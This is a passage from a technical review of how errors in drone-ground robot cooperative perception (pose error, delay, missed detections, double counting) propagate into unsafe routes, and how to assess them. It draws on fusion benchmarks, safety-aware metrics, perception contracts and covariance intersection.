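Altitude had a larger effect. At 25 m the drone raised AP by 71.0% with early fusion, 12.6% with instance-level fusion and 3.0% with late fusion. At 40 m the gains shrank to 41.0%, 2.3% and 0.9%. In scenes where the drone's height varied, early fusion still raised AP by 24.7%, but instance-level fusion scored 12.3% below the ground vehicle alone and late fusion 19.4% below. Wang and colleagues suggest that the losses came from the changing size of objects in the drone's images and the difficulty of aligning the two views.

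Altitude may not explain the whole of that result. Late fusion scored almost the same in the varied-height scenes (37.5) as at 25 m (37.7), but the ground vehicle's score on its own rose from 36.6 to 46.5, even though its cameras don't depend on the drone's height. Those scenes may have been easier, or the detector may have benefited from training on about twice as many recordings. The comparison within those scenes is still fair, and using the drone's detections gave worse results than ignoring them. An operating condition such as "altitude 20 to 60 m" therefore needs tests across the whole range, including changes of height.

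The simulator also supplied the relative pose, so these results include little or no heading error, which is the main source of error for a stationary hazard.

### A real vehicle and a real drone

In *V2U4Real*, Li, Xiang and colleagues (2026) used laser scanners on a car and a drone to record city streets, rural roads and a university campus. The drone flew 50 m up and stayed within 100 m of the car horizontally. Annotators drew about 700,000 boxes around cars, trucks, cyclists and pedestrians in 44 recordings. To imitate delay, Li and colleagues replaced the drone's current scan with one up to a second old.

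Their scoring is strict about position. A detection counts as correct if its box and the true box share at least half of the volume that the two fill together. A box of the right size can therefore be off by at most a third of its length or a third of its width. For a car 4.5 m long and 1.8 m wide, that is 1.5 m lengthways or 0.6 m sideways. A car travelling at 10 m/s covers 1.5 m in 0.15 s.

The table shows AP for cars and trucks. CoAlign and V2X-ViT are intermediate fusion methods designed to tolerate errors between vehicles.

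| Method | All ranges, no delay | All ranges, delayed | Within 50 m, no delay | Within 50 m, delayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle alone | 27.5 | 27.5 | 40.1 | 40.1 |
| Late fusion | 43.6 | 28.1 | 49.3 | 29.6 |
| Early fusion | 51.3 | 30.9 | 57.5 | 34.2 |
| V2X-ViT | 45.5 | 45.7 | 51.0 | 51.3 |
| CoAlign | 56.7 | 50.8 | 63.2 | 56.6 |

With delayed drone data, late fusion appears no worse than the vehicle alone over all ranges, scoring 28.1 against 27.5. But within 50 m, where a mistake leaves the least time to react, it scores more than ten points lower. Four of the nine fusion methods that Li and colleagues tested scored below the vehicle alone at this range when the drone's data were delayed. On a separate, harder set of recordings, the same four did so over all ranges, with late fusion scoring 23.5 against 28.3 for the vehicle alone.

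The definition of the *ground truth*, the list of real objects used for scoring, explains why the overall figures look kinder. Li and colleagues count every object that either vehicle's annotators marked:

$$GT = GT_v \cup GT_u$$

where $GT_v$ is the set marked in the car's data and $GT_u$ the set marked in the drone's. The car working alone therefore loses points for objects that only the drone could have detected, such as a van behind a building. Scored against its own labels, and over a somewhat different area, the same type of detector reached 67.1 instead of 27.5.

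This is a reasonable way to measure how much of a scene the team covers, and Wang and colleagues use the same definition within a fixed area around the vehicle. But it combines two effects that an assessor needs to separate. Fusion adds objects the vehicle could never have found, and it can also spoil detections the vehicle would have got right by itself. In the overall score for delayed late fusion, these gains and losses nearly cancel.

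Wu and Bai separate some of these cases for the simulated 25 m scenes. About 23% of the car labels fell only within the drone's camera images. The system scored 55.6 on these cars and 54.9 without combining the two vehicles' features, so nearly all of the score came from passing on the drone's own detections. On cars within both vehicles' images, combining the features raised the score from 42.2 to 72.1. The drone therefore helped with both groups, but the ground vehicle had no images of its own with which to improve the drone's detections of the first group.

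The labels in V2U4Real also hide some position errors. When both vehicles' annotators marked an object, Li and colleagues kept the car's label. When only the drone's scanner picked up an object, the label comes from the drone's data and is converted into the car's coordinates the same way as the detection. A relative-pose error then moves the label and the detection together, so it doesn't lower the score, even though it would put the object in the wrong place for a vehicle that had to drive around it.

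Li and colleagues estimated the remaining misalignment by comparing the two vehicles' boxes for the same objects:

| Direction | Mean difference | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | 2.4 m | 6.8 m |
| Sideways | 1.6 m | 2.9 m |
| Vertical | 1.0 m | 1.1 m |
| Heading | 0.1° | 1.5° |

The heading figure is plausible, and the example budget uses it. At 100 m, an error of 1.5° moves an object 2.6 m. The distances are harder to believe, because the annotators relied on overlap to match boxes, and two boxes for one car would seldom overlap if they were typically several metres apart. The same table gives a standard deviation of 48.4 m for an older data set recorded by two cars. The units may be wrong, so an assessor should check these distances against the published data before using them in a budget.

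Even if the misalignment is much smaller than the table suggests, it remained after software had aligned the two scans and people had adjusted the result by hand. A team of robots at work would have no one to make that adjustment.

### Correcting for pose error and delay

The results for CoAlign and V2X-ViT show that a team can recover much of what it loses to these errors. The simplest correction for delay is to move each object forward along its last known course. If the partner sends a position $p$ and a velocity $v$, the relying vehicle uses

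$$p^{+} = p + v\,\Delta t$$

Wu and Bai's system does this, and its AP still fell from 65.3 to 59.4 at a delay of 200 ms. One reason may be that its velocity estimates were poor, with an average error of 1.66 m/s for the cars it found. After 1 s, a car moving at 10 m/s would be 10 m out of place without correction, and a correction with that velocity error would reduce this to 1.66 m. For a person walking at 2 m/s, a correction with the same velocity error would only reduce the position error from 2 m to 1.66 m.

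The formula also assumes a constant velocity. A vehicle that starts braking at 2 m/s² just after the drone observes it will be 1 m short of its predicted position a second later. The relying vehicle also needs the report's age, which requires its clock to agree with the drone's.

V2X-ViT has a delay correction built into its neural network, and Li and colleagues credit this for its steady score. On the harder recordings, V2X-ViT scored 29.7 with or without delay, but this was barely above the 28.3 that the vehicle scored alone.

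CoAlign corrects the relative pose by finding objects that both vehicles have detected and adjusting the assumed poses until the two sets of boxes line up. *Assemble the Puzzle* (2025) describes a newer method for ground vehicles that works without sending extra data. With added pose noise of up to 1 m and 1°, it reports an AP of 65.7 for this method, compared with 61.4 for CoAlign.

Methods of this kind need landmarks that both vehicles can recognise. A street full of parked cars has plenty, but open ground may have none, and in rubble one slab looks much like another from above. Matching aerial and ground views is difficult even with clear pictures. *AeroGround* (Yi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 general-purpose vision-language models on pairs of simulated aerial and ground images. On questions about matching a single object, the best model was right half the time and people were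 right every time. Specialised alignment software works from measured shapes and positions, so it may do better, but a wrong match would make it shift the whole map.

Large pose errors can also make cooperating worse than working alone. *MMUSV-Sim* (2026) simulated uncrewed boats that share laser scans and added random pose errors with standard deviations of up to 1.2 m and 1.2°. At the highest error level, every fusion method scored lower than a single boat. An angular error of 1.2° shifts the estimated position of an object 200 m away by about 4.2 m. Delays of up to 600 ms lowered the scores less.

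*CoopOcc* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a system that divides the surroundings into small blocks and labels what fills each one. A delay of 1 s lowered its score from 62.8 to 60.3, and the largest pose error lowered it to 58.5. Its score for telling occupied space from free space hardly changed with delay, probably because most of a scene is stationary.

These results suggest that the most important source of error may be different on a hazardous site than on a road. Delay was so damaging in V2U4Real because the objects were cars in traffic. Ditches, walls and buried mines don't move unless the ground shifts, so errors in the relative pose are likely to matter more for them. The error estimate should still include delay for people and other robots on the site, because they move.

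### Outside road traffic

Most of the measurements so far come from roads. In *AGC-Drive*, Hou, Zou and colleagues (2025) recorded two cars and a drone in 14 kinds of driving scene. The scenes were 77.5% urban, 13.0% highway and 9.5% rural, and the closest to a hazardous site was a construction zone.

Hou and colleagues report that adding the drone changed the detection score by between −1.0 points (late fusion) and +3.3 points (early fusion). The gains are small compared with those in V2U4Real, perhaps because the second car already covered some of the first car's blind spots and the drone's scanner produced sparse data. The scores without a drone come from 400 scenes and the scores with one from a different selection of 200, so a change of a point or two could reflect the scenes rather than the drone.

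Hou and colleagues deliberately left real delays and alignment errors in the recordings. This makes the scores more realistic, but since nobody varied the errors, the data don't show how much each one lowers the scores.

In *AGT-CV*, Cai, Peterson and colleagues (2026) drove a ground robot by remote control along a forest trail, a forest road, a riverbank and a muddy field while a pilot kept a drone overhead. The recordings last about 29 minutes. Vehicle tracks in the muddy field were so deep that the robot nearly tipped over.

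AGT-CV tests accuracy only for terrain labels. Cai and colleagues took SAM 3, a general-purpose model that outlines regions in a picture, and measured how well its regions for mud, grass and other classes overlapped with those drawn by people. Without further training, the model scored 0.70 on the ground robot's pictures and 0.50 on the drone's. Training on pictures from both vehicles raised both scores to 0.73. The drone's pictures were therefore much harder for a model that had not learned from similar ones, and a team using a ready-made detector in the field can expect the same.

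However, the training and test pictures all came from the same muddy field, so the improved scores may not carry over to another site. Even a correct label doesn't always reveal a hazard. "Grass" was correct for the ground that hid a pitfall, and "mud" was correct for the tracks that nearly tipped the robot.

In AGT-CV, the ground robot's satellite receiver was accurate to within 3 m, and the two vehicles' recordings could be up to 200 ms out of step. At the robot's top speed of 1 m/s, the timing error amounts to only 0.2 m. But using 3 m instead of 0.5 m in the example budget raises the plain sum for a stationary drop from 2.1 to 4.6 m. Cai and colleagues say they did not aim for centimetre-level alignment, and they later improved the robot's track with laser data.

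AGT-CV doesn't test a map or an object list made from both vehicles' data, and no robot in it used the drone's observations to drive. Robots did drive that way in the field experiments by Cladera's and Miller's groups, but those experiments mainly counted goals reached and interventions. The West Virginia tunnel tests measured only position errors. None of the four data sets in this section measures how often a drone misses a hole, how far a detector places a hole from its real edge, or how smoke and dust change either figure. A team preparing to work in a minefield or a damaged reactor building would have to measure these itself.

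### Why average precision is a weak safety measure

An assessor will often have little information besides average precision (AP). To calculate it, software sorts all detections by the detector's confidence and works down the list, matching each one to a real object or marking it as false. At each step it calculates precision, the share of detections so far that are correct, and recall, the share of real objects found so far. AP is the mean precision over the range of recall.

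This average covers many confidence settings, but a robot in operation uses only one. A detector with a good AP can still miss many objects at the setting its operators choose to avoid constant false alarms.

AP also depends on how close a detection must be to the real object to count as correct. Wu and Bai's 65.3 is the mean of four scores: 44.2 at a matching distance of 0.5 m, 66.4 at 1 m, 73.1 at 2 m and 77.7 at 4 m. At 4 m, a detection 3.9 m from the real car counts as correct. For a robot that must pass within half a metre of an edge, the relevant figure is closer to 44 than to 65.

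AP does not depend on the direction of an error, but a vehicle's safety can. A robot stops early if its map shows an obstacle 1 m too close, but may hit the obstacle if the map shows it 1 m too far away. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) presents scores that penalise placing objects too far away. In driving simulations, the correlation between AP and the collision rate had a strength of 0.70, where 1 is perfect. One of the paper's measures, which combines a standard detection score with a penalty for leaving part of an object uncovered, reached 0.93.

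Liao and colleagues examined a car that receives data from roadside sensors. With laser scanners alone, cooperation raised its score from 57.0 to 67.5 by the ordinary measure, but only from 55.1 to 55.8 by a measure that penalised distance errors. With cameras and scanners together, cooperation kept a lead of 7.5 points. The combined data tended to place objects slightly too far from the car. These tests didn't include a drone, but a drone's view differs from a ground robot's even more than a roadside sensor's does from a car's, so air-ground teams should check for the same bias.

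A driving system with a lower standard detection score can still drive more safely. When Liao and colleagues retrained a system to focus more on the near side of each object, its general detection score fell from 52.4 to 51.5, but its collision rate in planning tests on recorded traffic also fell, from 0.111% to 0.078%.

AP also gives every object in a class the same weight, regardless of position. Missing a parked car 45 m behind the vehicle lowers the score as much as missing one directly ahead. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) proposes a version that counts only visible objects that significantly affect the vehicle's planned motion. It also measures errors at the corners of each box, because a box with the correct centre can still stick out in the wrong direction. *EPSM* (2025) warns that detectors with high precision and recall can still make mistakes that lead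 to severe accidents, and scores errors by the risk they create.

These alternatives come from road driving and would need adapting because a drop has no box around it and a robot can't treat the drop's far edge like the back of a car. For the example team, an assessor would do better to measure the share of drops that the drone misses at the confidence setting in use, and how far beyond the real edge it places the edges it finds. The example drone's 5% miss rate is far lower than the roughly 26% in Wu and Bai's test on cars.

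## How an inherited error becomes an unsafe route

A 2 m error in the position of a drop does no harm if the ground robot stays 50 m away, but it can destroy a robot whose route follows the edge. An assessor therefore needs to know both the size of an inherited error and how the planner handles it.

### Planning on a shared risk map

*UGV-Conditioned Multi-UAV Informative Planning on a Shared Exposure Belief* (Oerlemans, Shi and Popović, 2026) simulates drones that search for danger zones while a ground robot drives to a goal. The vehicles share a map divided into 10 m cells. Each cell has a hazard rate $\lambda$, roughly the chance of harm per second the robot spends there. The true rate is unknown, so the map stores a log-normal distribution for it: the logarithm of $\lambda$ follows a normal curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. This keeps the rate above zero and leaves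 a small chance that it is very high.

The planner needs one number per cell. It uses the expected hazard plus a multiple of its standard deviation (SD):

$$\lambda_{\text{risk}} = k\,\big(\mathbb{E}[\lambda] + \alpha\,\text{SD}[\lambda]\big)$$

$$\mathbb{E}[\lambda] = e^{\mu+\sigma^2/2}, \qquad \text{SD}[\lambda] = \mathbb{E}[\lambda]\sqrt{e^{\sigma^2}-1}$$

The factor $k$ is normally 1 and rises to 6.52 where a drone has found a threat. The constant $\alpha$, set to 0.5, penalizes uncertain ground, so the robot tends to avoid places that no drone has observed.

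The planner then looks for the route with the lowest total of driving time $T$ and weighted exposure $E$:

$$T + \beta E, \qquad E = \sum_j \lambda_{\text{risk},j}\,\Delta t_j$$

where $\Delta t_j$ is the time spent in cell $j$. With $\beta$ at 2,000 s, the robot would accept a detour of up to 2,000 s to avoid one unit of exposure. If the rates are right, the chance of harm on the route is $1 - e^{-E}$. The robot replans whenever a drone finds a threat, and the drones then concentrate on the area around the new route.

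The team ran 100 trials on maps 5 km square, each with ten hidden threats and three drones. The robot's exposure was 38% lower than with a baseline that used the same drones and also replanned around threats, but relied on terrain types instead of a hazard distribution. Planning with every threat known in advance would have reduced exposure by roughly another 28%.

In these trials, a drone instantly detected every threat within 200 m, so the 38% is the benefit of better planning when reports are correct. Oerlemans and colleagues also ran tests with missed detections, sensor noise and lost messages. They report that performance fell and the ranking of the methods stayed broadly the same, but they give no figures.

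Even with perfect detection, the drones found only 45% to 55% of the priority threats before the robot reached that part of its route, depending on how they divided up the area. In tests with one drone, surveying the whole area before the robot set off found all of them in time and cut the threat-related penalty from 532 s to 3 s. The survey took 54 minutes, a delay that could matter little in a minefield but a lot in a search for survivors.

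### How a false "clear" attracts the robot

When a drone observes a cell, the software reduces $\sigma$ to $(1 - 0.95s)\,\sigma$, where $s$ rises from 0 to 1 as the drone covers the cell more thoroughly. Like the formula for merging two vehicles' estimates, this one does not include what the drone found, so a thorough look at a cell with a hidden danger lowers the cell's cost as much as a thorough look at a safe one. Coverage also accumulates over repeated looks. Two passes with a confidence of 0.8 each give a coverage of $1 - 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.96$, even if leaves cover the same hole both times.

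Suppose the example ground robot can reach its goal by a track, which the drone has already observed, or by a short cut. Both routes began with $\sigma = 0.5$, the paper's value for unknown terrain, and full observation reduces $\sigma$ to 0.025. The hazard rates below are invented, and the example ignores a smaller adjustment the software makes to $\mu$.

| | Track | Short cut |
|---|---|---|
| Driving time at 1.5 m/s | 200 s | 140 s |
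| Median hazard rate, $e^{\mu}$ | 0.0001 per s | 0.0003 per s |
| Cost before the drone observes the short cut | 241 s | 261 s |
| Cost after it reports no threat there | 241 s | 225 s |
| Cost after it reports a threat on half of the short cut | 241 s | 460 s |

Before the drone flies over the short cut, the robot plans to take the track. If the drone then reports no threat, the short cut becomes the better-scoring route and the robot switches to it.

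Suppose there is a threat on half of the short cut and the drone misses it. The robot takes the short cut, where its chance of harm is 14.8%, instead of the track, where it is 2.0%. Without the drone's visit, the robot would have stayed on the track.

Making the planner more cautious about uncertainty doesn't solve this. Observing a cell lowers its risk figure by 29% when $\alpha = 0.5$ and by 55% when $\alpha = 2$, so a higher $\alpha$ makes the planner favor a falsely "clear" cell more strongly. The drone is also unlikely to go back and check, because the software gives it little reward for looking again at a cell it has already covered well.

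Having more routes to choose from can make an unsafe choice more likely. Suppose there are ten gaps through a field of rubble, each with a drop in it. The example drone misses any given drop 5% of the time, so the chance that at least one gap looks clear is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or 40%. If one does, the planner will choose it. Because the robot avoids the drops the drone reports, the drops left on its route are mostly ones the drone missed.

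*MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) estimates that only 19.9% of severe perception errors in motorway driving can become failures of the whole vehicle. We can't assume the share is similarly low for an air-ground team whose planner seeks out ground that looks empty.

### From a miss rate to a chance of harm

If the example drone's misses are independent, it has a 64% chance of missing at least one of the 20 drops on a run. The chance of exactly one miss is 38%, and the chance of two or more is 26%. To reduce the chance of any miss to 1% per run, the drone would have to miss no more than about one drop in 2,000.

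Real misses may cluster. Suppose the drone misses half of all drops on the one day in ten when leaves cover the ground, and none on other days. Its average miss rate is still 5%, but only 10% of runs contain a miss, and those runs contain about ten misses each. Tests run only on days without leaf cover would reveal little about how the drone performs when leaves cover the ground.

The 64% figure also treats each drop as a single event, but a vehicle that receives new detections as it drives may correct an early mistake or make a new one. Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2021) model this in *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* using a *confusion matrix*, a table of how often a detector gives each label to each kind of object. They feed the matrix into a *Markov chain*, a model in which the chance of each next state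 depends only on the present one.

In their example, a car drives along a row of cells and must stop just before a pedestrian on the pavement. At each step, the detector labels the pedestrian correctly with probability 10/15, as some other object with probability 2/15, and as empty pavement with probability 3/15. The controller believes every label. It slows down for a pedestrian or an object and speeds up for an empty pavement. A car that starts at the top speed of 10 has to get one of the two slowing labels nine times in a row and then the correct label at the end:

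$$\left(\tfrac{12}{15}\right)^9 \times \tfrac{10}{15} \approx 0.0895$$

A detector that is right two-thirds of the time stops this car on only 9% of approaches. (The paper prints this as 0.895, with the decimal point misplaced.) Slower cars do better because they have more steps to recover. Tuning the detector to miss fewer pedestrians also makes the car stop more often when there is no pedestrian, so no single setting is best for every requirement.

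In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023), Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues applied the idea to an experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft along taxiways by camera. They built the matrix from 11,108 images and used model-checking software to calculate the chance of leaving the taxiway or turning too far. Adding a check that rejected doubtful images raised the accuracy of the heading labels from 70% to 76% and lowered the calculated chance of failure. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) relates perception failures to the probability of a serious accident at road junctions.

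For the example team, the states would be the ground robot's speed and its distance from the drop, and the labels would be "drop" and "clear". The calculation is easy once the matrix exists, but the matrix may not describe the site. For example, a matrix measured over dry grass may be wrong over wet rubble. Păsăreanu and colleagues assume that the mix of images never changes and that the test images are independent samples from it.

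A matrix can also be inaccurate at the site where it was measured. Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* that its entries are estimates from limited data, and that performance varies within each state. If one state covers every distance from 20 to 40 m, for example, an average over that range will be too optimistic at 40 m. Ignoring either problem can make an unsafe system pass. They replace each probability with a range wide enough to cover both problems, then calculate the worst case. In simulated emergency braking, the resulting safety estimates were conservative, while those from simpler models sometimes were not.

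### Errors that last

The assumption most likely to fail in an air-ground team is that the detector's errors are independent from one step to the next. *The missing link* (2021) explains that position errors caused by rain can be independent, but errors caused by the way an oncoming car's surface reflects light will keep happening. Similarly, a detector that misses a hole because leaves cover it will keep missing it.

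Suppose the example drone takes five photographs of each drop and misses it in 5% of photographs. If the errors are independent, the chance of missing a given drop in all five is $0.05^5$, and the chance of missing at least one of the 20 drops in a run is about 1 in 160,000. If whatever hides a drop in one photograph hides it in all five, that chance rises to 64%, even though the measured miss rate is the same. If only 1% of drops stay hidden in every photograph, the chance is still 18%.

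A model can include such errors by making the chance of detecting an object depend on whether the detector saw it at the previous step. Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, use a Markov chain with two states, "detected" and "not detected". One parameter sets the share of time in each state, and another sets how long a state lasts on average. They tested detection gaps averaging up to 10 s in a driving simulator and argue that one long gap may matter more than the average error.

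*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a case where a crash depends on how long the detector keeps missing a stopped car. The moving car's tracking software forgets the stopped car after nine missed detections in a row, and five more misses lead to a crash. At ten frames per second, these 14 misses take 1.4 s. If the detector misses 5% of frames independently, 14 misses in a row will practically never happen, but if the same 5% comes in gaps that last 2 s on average, about half of the gaps are long enough to cause a crash.

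An assessor should therefore ask for the lengths of the gaps as well as the miss rate. For stationary hazards, the useful figure is the share that the drone misses on every pass.

### Proving safety within a stated bound

A *perception contract* replaces probabilities with a limit on the error. For each true state $x$, such as the robot's real distance from an edge, the contract gives a set $M(x)$ of estimates that the perception system may produce. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, set two conditions:

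- Conformance: in the stated conditions, the real system's estimate always falls within $M(x)$.
- Correctness: the vehicle stays safe whichever estimate in $M(x)$ its controller receives.

If both hold, the vehicle is safe in those conditions. The proof covers every sequence of errors within the limit, so it applies whether errors are independent or last all day.

The example team's error budget leads to a contract between the two robots. The drone must always report the position of a drop's edge to within 2.1 m, and the ground robot must begin stopping 3.41 m before the reported edge. In the worst case, the real edge is 2.1 m closer to the robot than reported, which leaves exactly the 1.31 m that the robot needs to stop.

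The proof fails for a drop that the drone doesn't report, since there is no reported edge to measure from. The contract would need a second clause stating that no cell marked clear contains a drop. The example drone breaks this clause for 5% of drops, so a proof that relied on it would not cover them.

Li and colleagues had a similar gap in their main case, a simulated aircraft landing by camera. Their software narrowed the range of lighting until it could prove the landing safe for every estimate that met the contract. In the lighting conditions that remained, 92.4% of the sampled estimates met the contract, so the proof did not cover the other 7.6%.

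All 30 test landings in those conditions were safe, although one left the region predicted by the proof. In lighting the software excluded, eight out of ten landings broke the safety requirement. The method was therefore good at finding dangerous conditions, such as glare from a low sun, even though its proof was incomplete. Its conformance figure also depends on operating conditions being similar to those sampled.

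A moving robot doesn't know its true state, so it can't look up the error bound that the contract gives for that state. Instead, it can work backwards from an estimate to the set of true states that could have produced it. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) passes this kind of error bound to the planning software. In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) have the controller act on the riskiest state in the set.

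They tested this on simulated cars that follow a lane and keep their distance from the vehicle in front. The method prevented 33 of 45 safety violations and lengthened journeys by an average of 2.8%. They attribute the other 12 violations to cases where the true state fell outside the calculated set.

For a reported drop, the ground robot could assume that the edge is at the nearest plausible position. Cells with no reported drop are harder to handle. If the drone sometimes misses drops, any of these cells could contain one, and a robot that always assumed the worst would never move. The designer has to either state what chance of a missed drop is acceptable or slow the robot down until it can stop within the range of its own sensors.

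### Scoring errors by the danger they create

Several other alternatives to average precision give extra weight to dangerous errors. *Risk Ranked Recall* (2021) groups objects by collision risk and calculates the share detected in each group. *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective* (2022) gives each object a criticality. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) also accounts for how long detection takes, and can score cooperative perception.

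Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Cooperative Perception for Occlusion Risk Mitigation*, apply the same thinking to road users hidden behind other vehicles or buildings. While one is hidden from another, their metric gives the pair a risk intensity between 0 and 1:

$$P = \min\left(1, \frac{k\,\Delta v}{d^2}\right)$$

Here $\Delta v$ is their relative speed, $d$ is the distance between them, and $k$ is larger when they are on course to collide. Adding up $P$ over the time one is hidden gives a total that counts both a brief serious danger and a long mild one.

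They used recorded traffic to calculate how this risk would change if some vehicles shared what they detected. With half of the vehicles sharing, the average of the worst tenth of risks was 65% to 82% of its original level, depending on the place. With 90% sharing, it was 16% to 42%, and with all sharing, it fell to zero or nearly zero in most places. Some risk remained at a merging lane, where certain vehicles were hidden from all the others. Sharing reduced risk far more when vehicles without transmitters could also receive warnings. The risk was lower with a quarter of vehicles broadcasting to all than with three-quarters sharing only among themselves.

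These results show how much danger shared observations could remove, but they assume instant communication and count anything in range and in clear view as detected. Under this metric, a drone hovering over a hole would reduce the risk from the hole to zero even if its software did not recognise it. The metric is also only a proxy for collisions.

Metrics based on the vehicle's present motion can also underrate errors that affect route planning. A missed drop on the short cut may score as unimportant while the robot is on the track, even though the miss is about to make the planner choose the short cut. An assessor has to run the planner again to detect this.

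### Testing which reports the route depends on

A *sensitivity test* changes one of the partner's reports, reruns the planner and records how much the real risk changes. It needs a simulation or a surveyed test site, where the assessor knows the true hazards. If $m$ is the original map and $m_i$ is the map with report $i$ changed, the result is

$$\Delta_i = R(\text{route planned on } m_i) - R(\text{route planned on } m)$$

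where $R$ is the risk of driving the route through the true hazards. Calculating $R$ from the altered map would defeat the purpose, because deleting a report of a threat would then appear to make the site safer.

The table applies the test to the track and the short cut, with a real threat on half of the short cut.

| Change to the drone's reports | Route chosen | Real chance of harm | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
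| None | Track | 2.0% | |
| Delete the threat on the short cut | Short cut | 14.8% | +12.8 points |
| Delete every observation of the short cut | Track | 2.0% | 0 |
| Add a false threat on half of the track | Track | 2.0% | 0 |
| Make both of the last two changes | Short cut | 14.8% | +12.8 points |

Deleting the threat report is dangerous, but deleting everything the drone observed on the short cut is not, because the penalty for taking an unobserved short cut is high enough to keep the robot away. The assessor can rank the errors by multiplying each change in risk by the probability of the error, then use the ranking to decide which rows of the dependence table need the most testing. For example, if the drone misses 5% of threats, the missing report adds an average of 0.64 percentage points to the chance of harm.

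Moving a reported edge by 0.5 m may not affect the route, while moving it by 2 m may open a gap that the planner then uses. The assessor should therefore try several position errors, up to the largest in the error budget, and several delays.

The last row of the table shows that changing one report at a time can miss dangerous combinations, because two errors that are harmless separately can together send the robot into the threat. With 20 drops and three kinds of change to each, there are 60 single changes but 1,770 pairs. A simulator may be able to run them all, but on a physical test site the assessor would have to choose which pairs to test, starting with those that a single fault could produce, such as a heading error that moves every drop on the map.

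## Checking whether the same information has been counted twice

Two reports that agree may come from the same evidence. In the example team's loop, the ground robot locates itself on a map that the drone built from the ground robot's own earlier position estimate. Treating that estimate as new evidence is *double counting*. Noack, Baum and Hanebeck also call this "data incest" in *Covariance Intersection in Nonlinear Estimation based on Pseudo Gaussian Densities*.

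Double counting may leave the estimate itself unchanged, but it makes the reported uncertainty too small, so the vehicle's planner allows too little clearance.

### How a returned estimate shrinks the claimed error

When two estimates of the same quantity, $\hat x_1$ and $\hat x_2$, have independent errors with variances $P_1$ and $P_2$, the merged variance $P$ follows the rule given earlier for terrain costs, in which inverse variances add. The merged estimate weights each one by the inverse of its variance:

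$$\hat x = P\left(\frac{\hat x_1}{P_1} + \frac{\hat x_2}{P_2}\right)$$

Two estimates with a variance of 1 m² therefore give a merged variance of 0.5 m².

Suppose the ground robot estimates its position along a track with a variance of 1 m². It sends this estimate to the drone, which adds no information and sends back a copy. If the robot treats the copy as new information, its position estimate stays the same but its calculated variance halves. Each time they repeat the exchange with the updated estimate, the variance halves again. After five rounds the calculated variance is 1/32 m², which implies a typical error of 0.18 m, while the actual typical error is still 1 m.

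The rule fails because the errors are not independent. For two estimates with equal variance $P$ whose errors have correlation $\rho$, the true variance of their average is

$$\frac{1+\rho}{2}\,P$$

This is $P/2$ when $\rho = 0$ and $P$ when one estimate is a copy of the other ($\rho = 1$). Most real exchanges fall in between.

Overconfidence can also stop a robot from correcting itself, because many estimators reject measurements that lie too far from their predictions. A common test divides the squared difference between the two by their combined variance and rejects the measurement if the result exceeds a limit, usually 3.84 in one dimension. If a satellite fix with a standard deviation of 0.2 m puts the robot 1 m from its estimate, the correct variance gives $1/(1 + 0.04) = 0.96$, and the fix is accepted. The variance claimed after five rounds gives $1/(0.031 + 0.04) \approx 14$, so the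 robot rejects the fix that would have corrected it. The tracking software in *Federated Calibration of Motion Uncertainty for UAV Tracking in Multi-Operator ISAC Systems* (2026) uses a test of this kind and keeps its own prediction whenever a measurement fails.

### Covariance intersection

*Covariance intersection*, which Julier and Uhlmann introduced in 1997, merges two estimates safely without knowing how their errors are related. It relies on an inequality that holds for any numbers $a$ and $b$ and any $\omega$ between 0 and 1:

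$$(a+b)^2 \le \frac{a^2}{\omega} + \frac{b^2}{1-\omega}$$

The right side exceeds the left by $\big((1-\omega)a - \omega b\big)^2 / \big(\omega(1-\omega)\big)$, which is never negative.

If the merged estimate gives weight $k$ to the first estimate and $1-k$ to the second, its error is $k e_1 + (1-k)e_2$. Putting these two terms into the inequality and taking expected values gives

$$\text{true variance} \le k^2\,\frac{P_1}{\omega} + (1-k)^2\,\frac{P_2}{1-\omega}$$

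The unknown covariance has disappeared. The right side is the variance that the merged estimate would have if the errors were independent and had the larger variances $P_1/\omega$ and $P_2/(1-\omega)$. The software can therefore enlarge both variances and then apply the ordinary rule. For positions in two or three dimensions, $P_1$ and $P_2$ become covariance matrices, and the result is

$$P^{-1} = \omega P_1^{-1} + (1-\omega)P_2^{-1}$$

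$$\hat x = P\left(\omega P_1^{-1}\hat x_1 + (1-\omega)P_2^{-1}\hat x_2\right)$$

*Revisiting Split Covariance Intersection* (Cros, Amblard and colleagues, 2025) derives the matrix version by the same two steps. The bound holds for any covariance between the errors, so the merged estimate is never overconfident if neither input is. Noack and colleagues state the same condition.

Any $\omega$ is safe, so a poor choice only reduces accuracy. Software usually picks the value that minimizes either the trace of $P$, which is the sum of the variances, or its determinant, which corresponds to the size of the region of likely positions. With two estimates the search is easy. *Federated Calibration*, for example, tries 101 evenly spaced values.

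This caution can waste information, most clearly when two estimates of one quantity are equally good. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (Graf, 2026) gives the case where both variances are 1. Covariance intersection returns a variance of 1, whereas the rule for independent estimates returns 0.5. In the five-round exchange, covariance intersection would correctly keep the claimed variance at 1 m². But it would also do so if the drone had sent a truly independent measurement of the same quality, so the team would gain nothing from that measurement. When two estimates of a single quantity have different variances, the method keeps the one with the smaller variance.

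In two dimensions, covariance intersection can produce a lower total variance than either estimate has alone. Suppose the ground robot's estimate has a variance of 1 m² along the track and 4 m² across it, and the drone's has the reverse. With $\omega = 0.5$, the merged variance is 1.6 m² in each direction, so the total falls from 5 to 3.2 m². The rule for independent estimates would give a total of 1.6 m². Air-ground teams can benefit because a heading error mostly shifts distant objects sideways, so two vehicles looking from different directions often have errors that are largest in different directions.

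### Using what is known about the shared part

A team often knows something about how its errors are related. *Split covariance intersection* divides each variance into a part that may be shared, $S$, and a part that is known to be independent, $I$:

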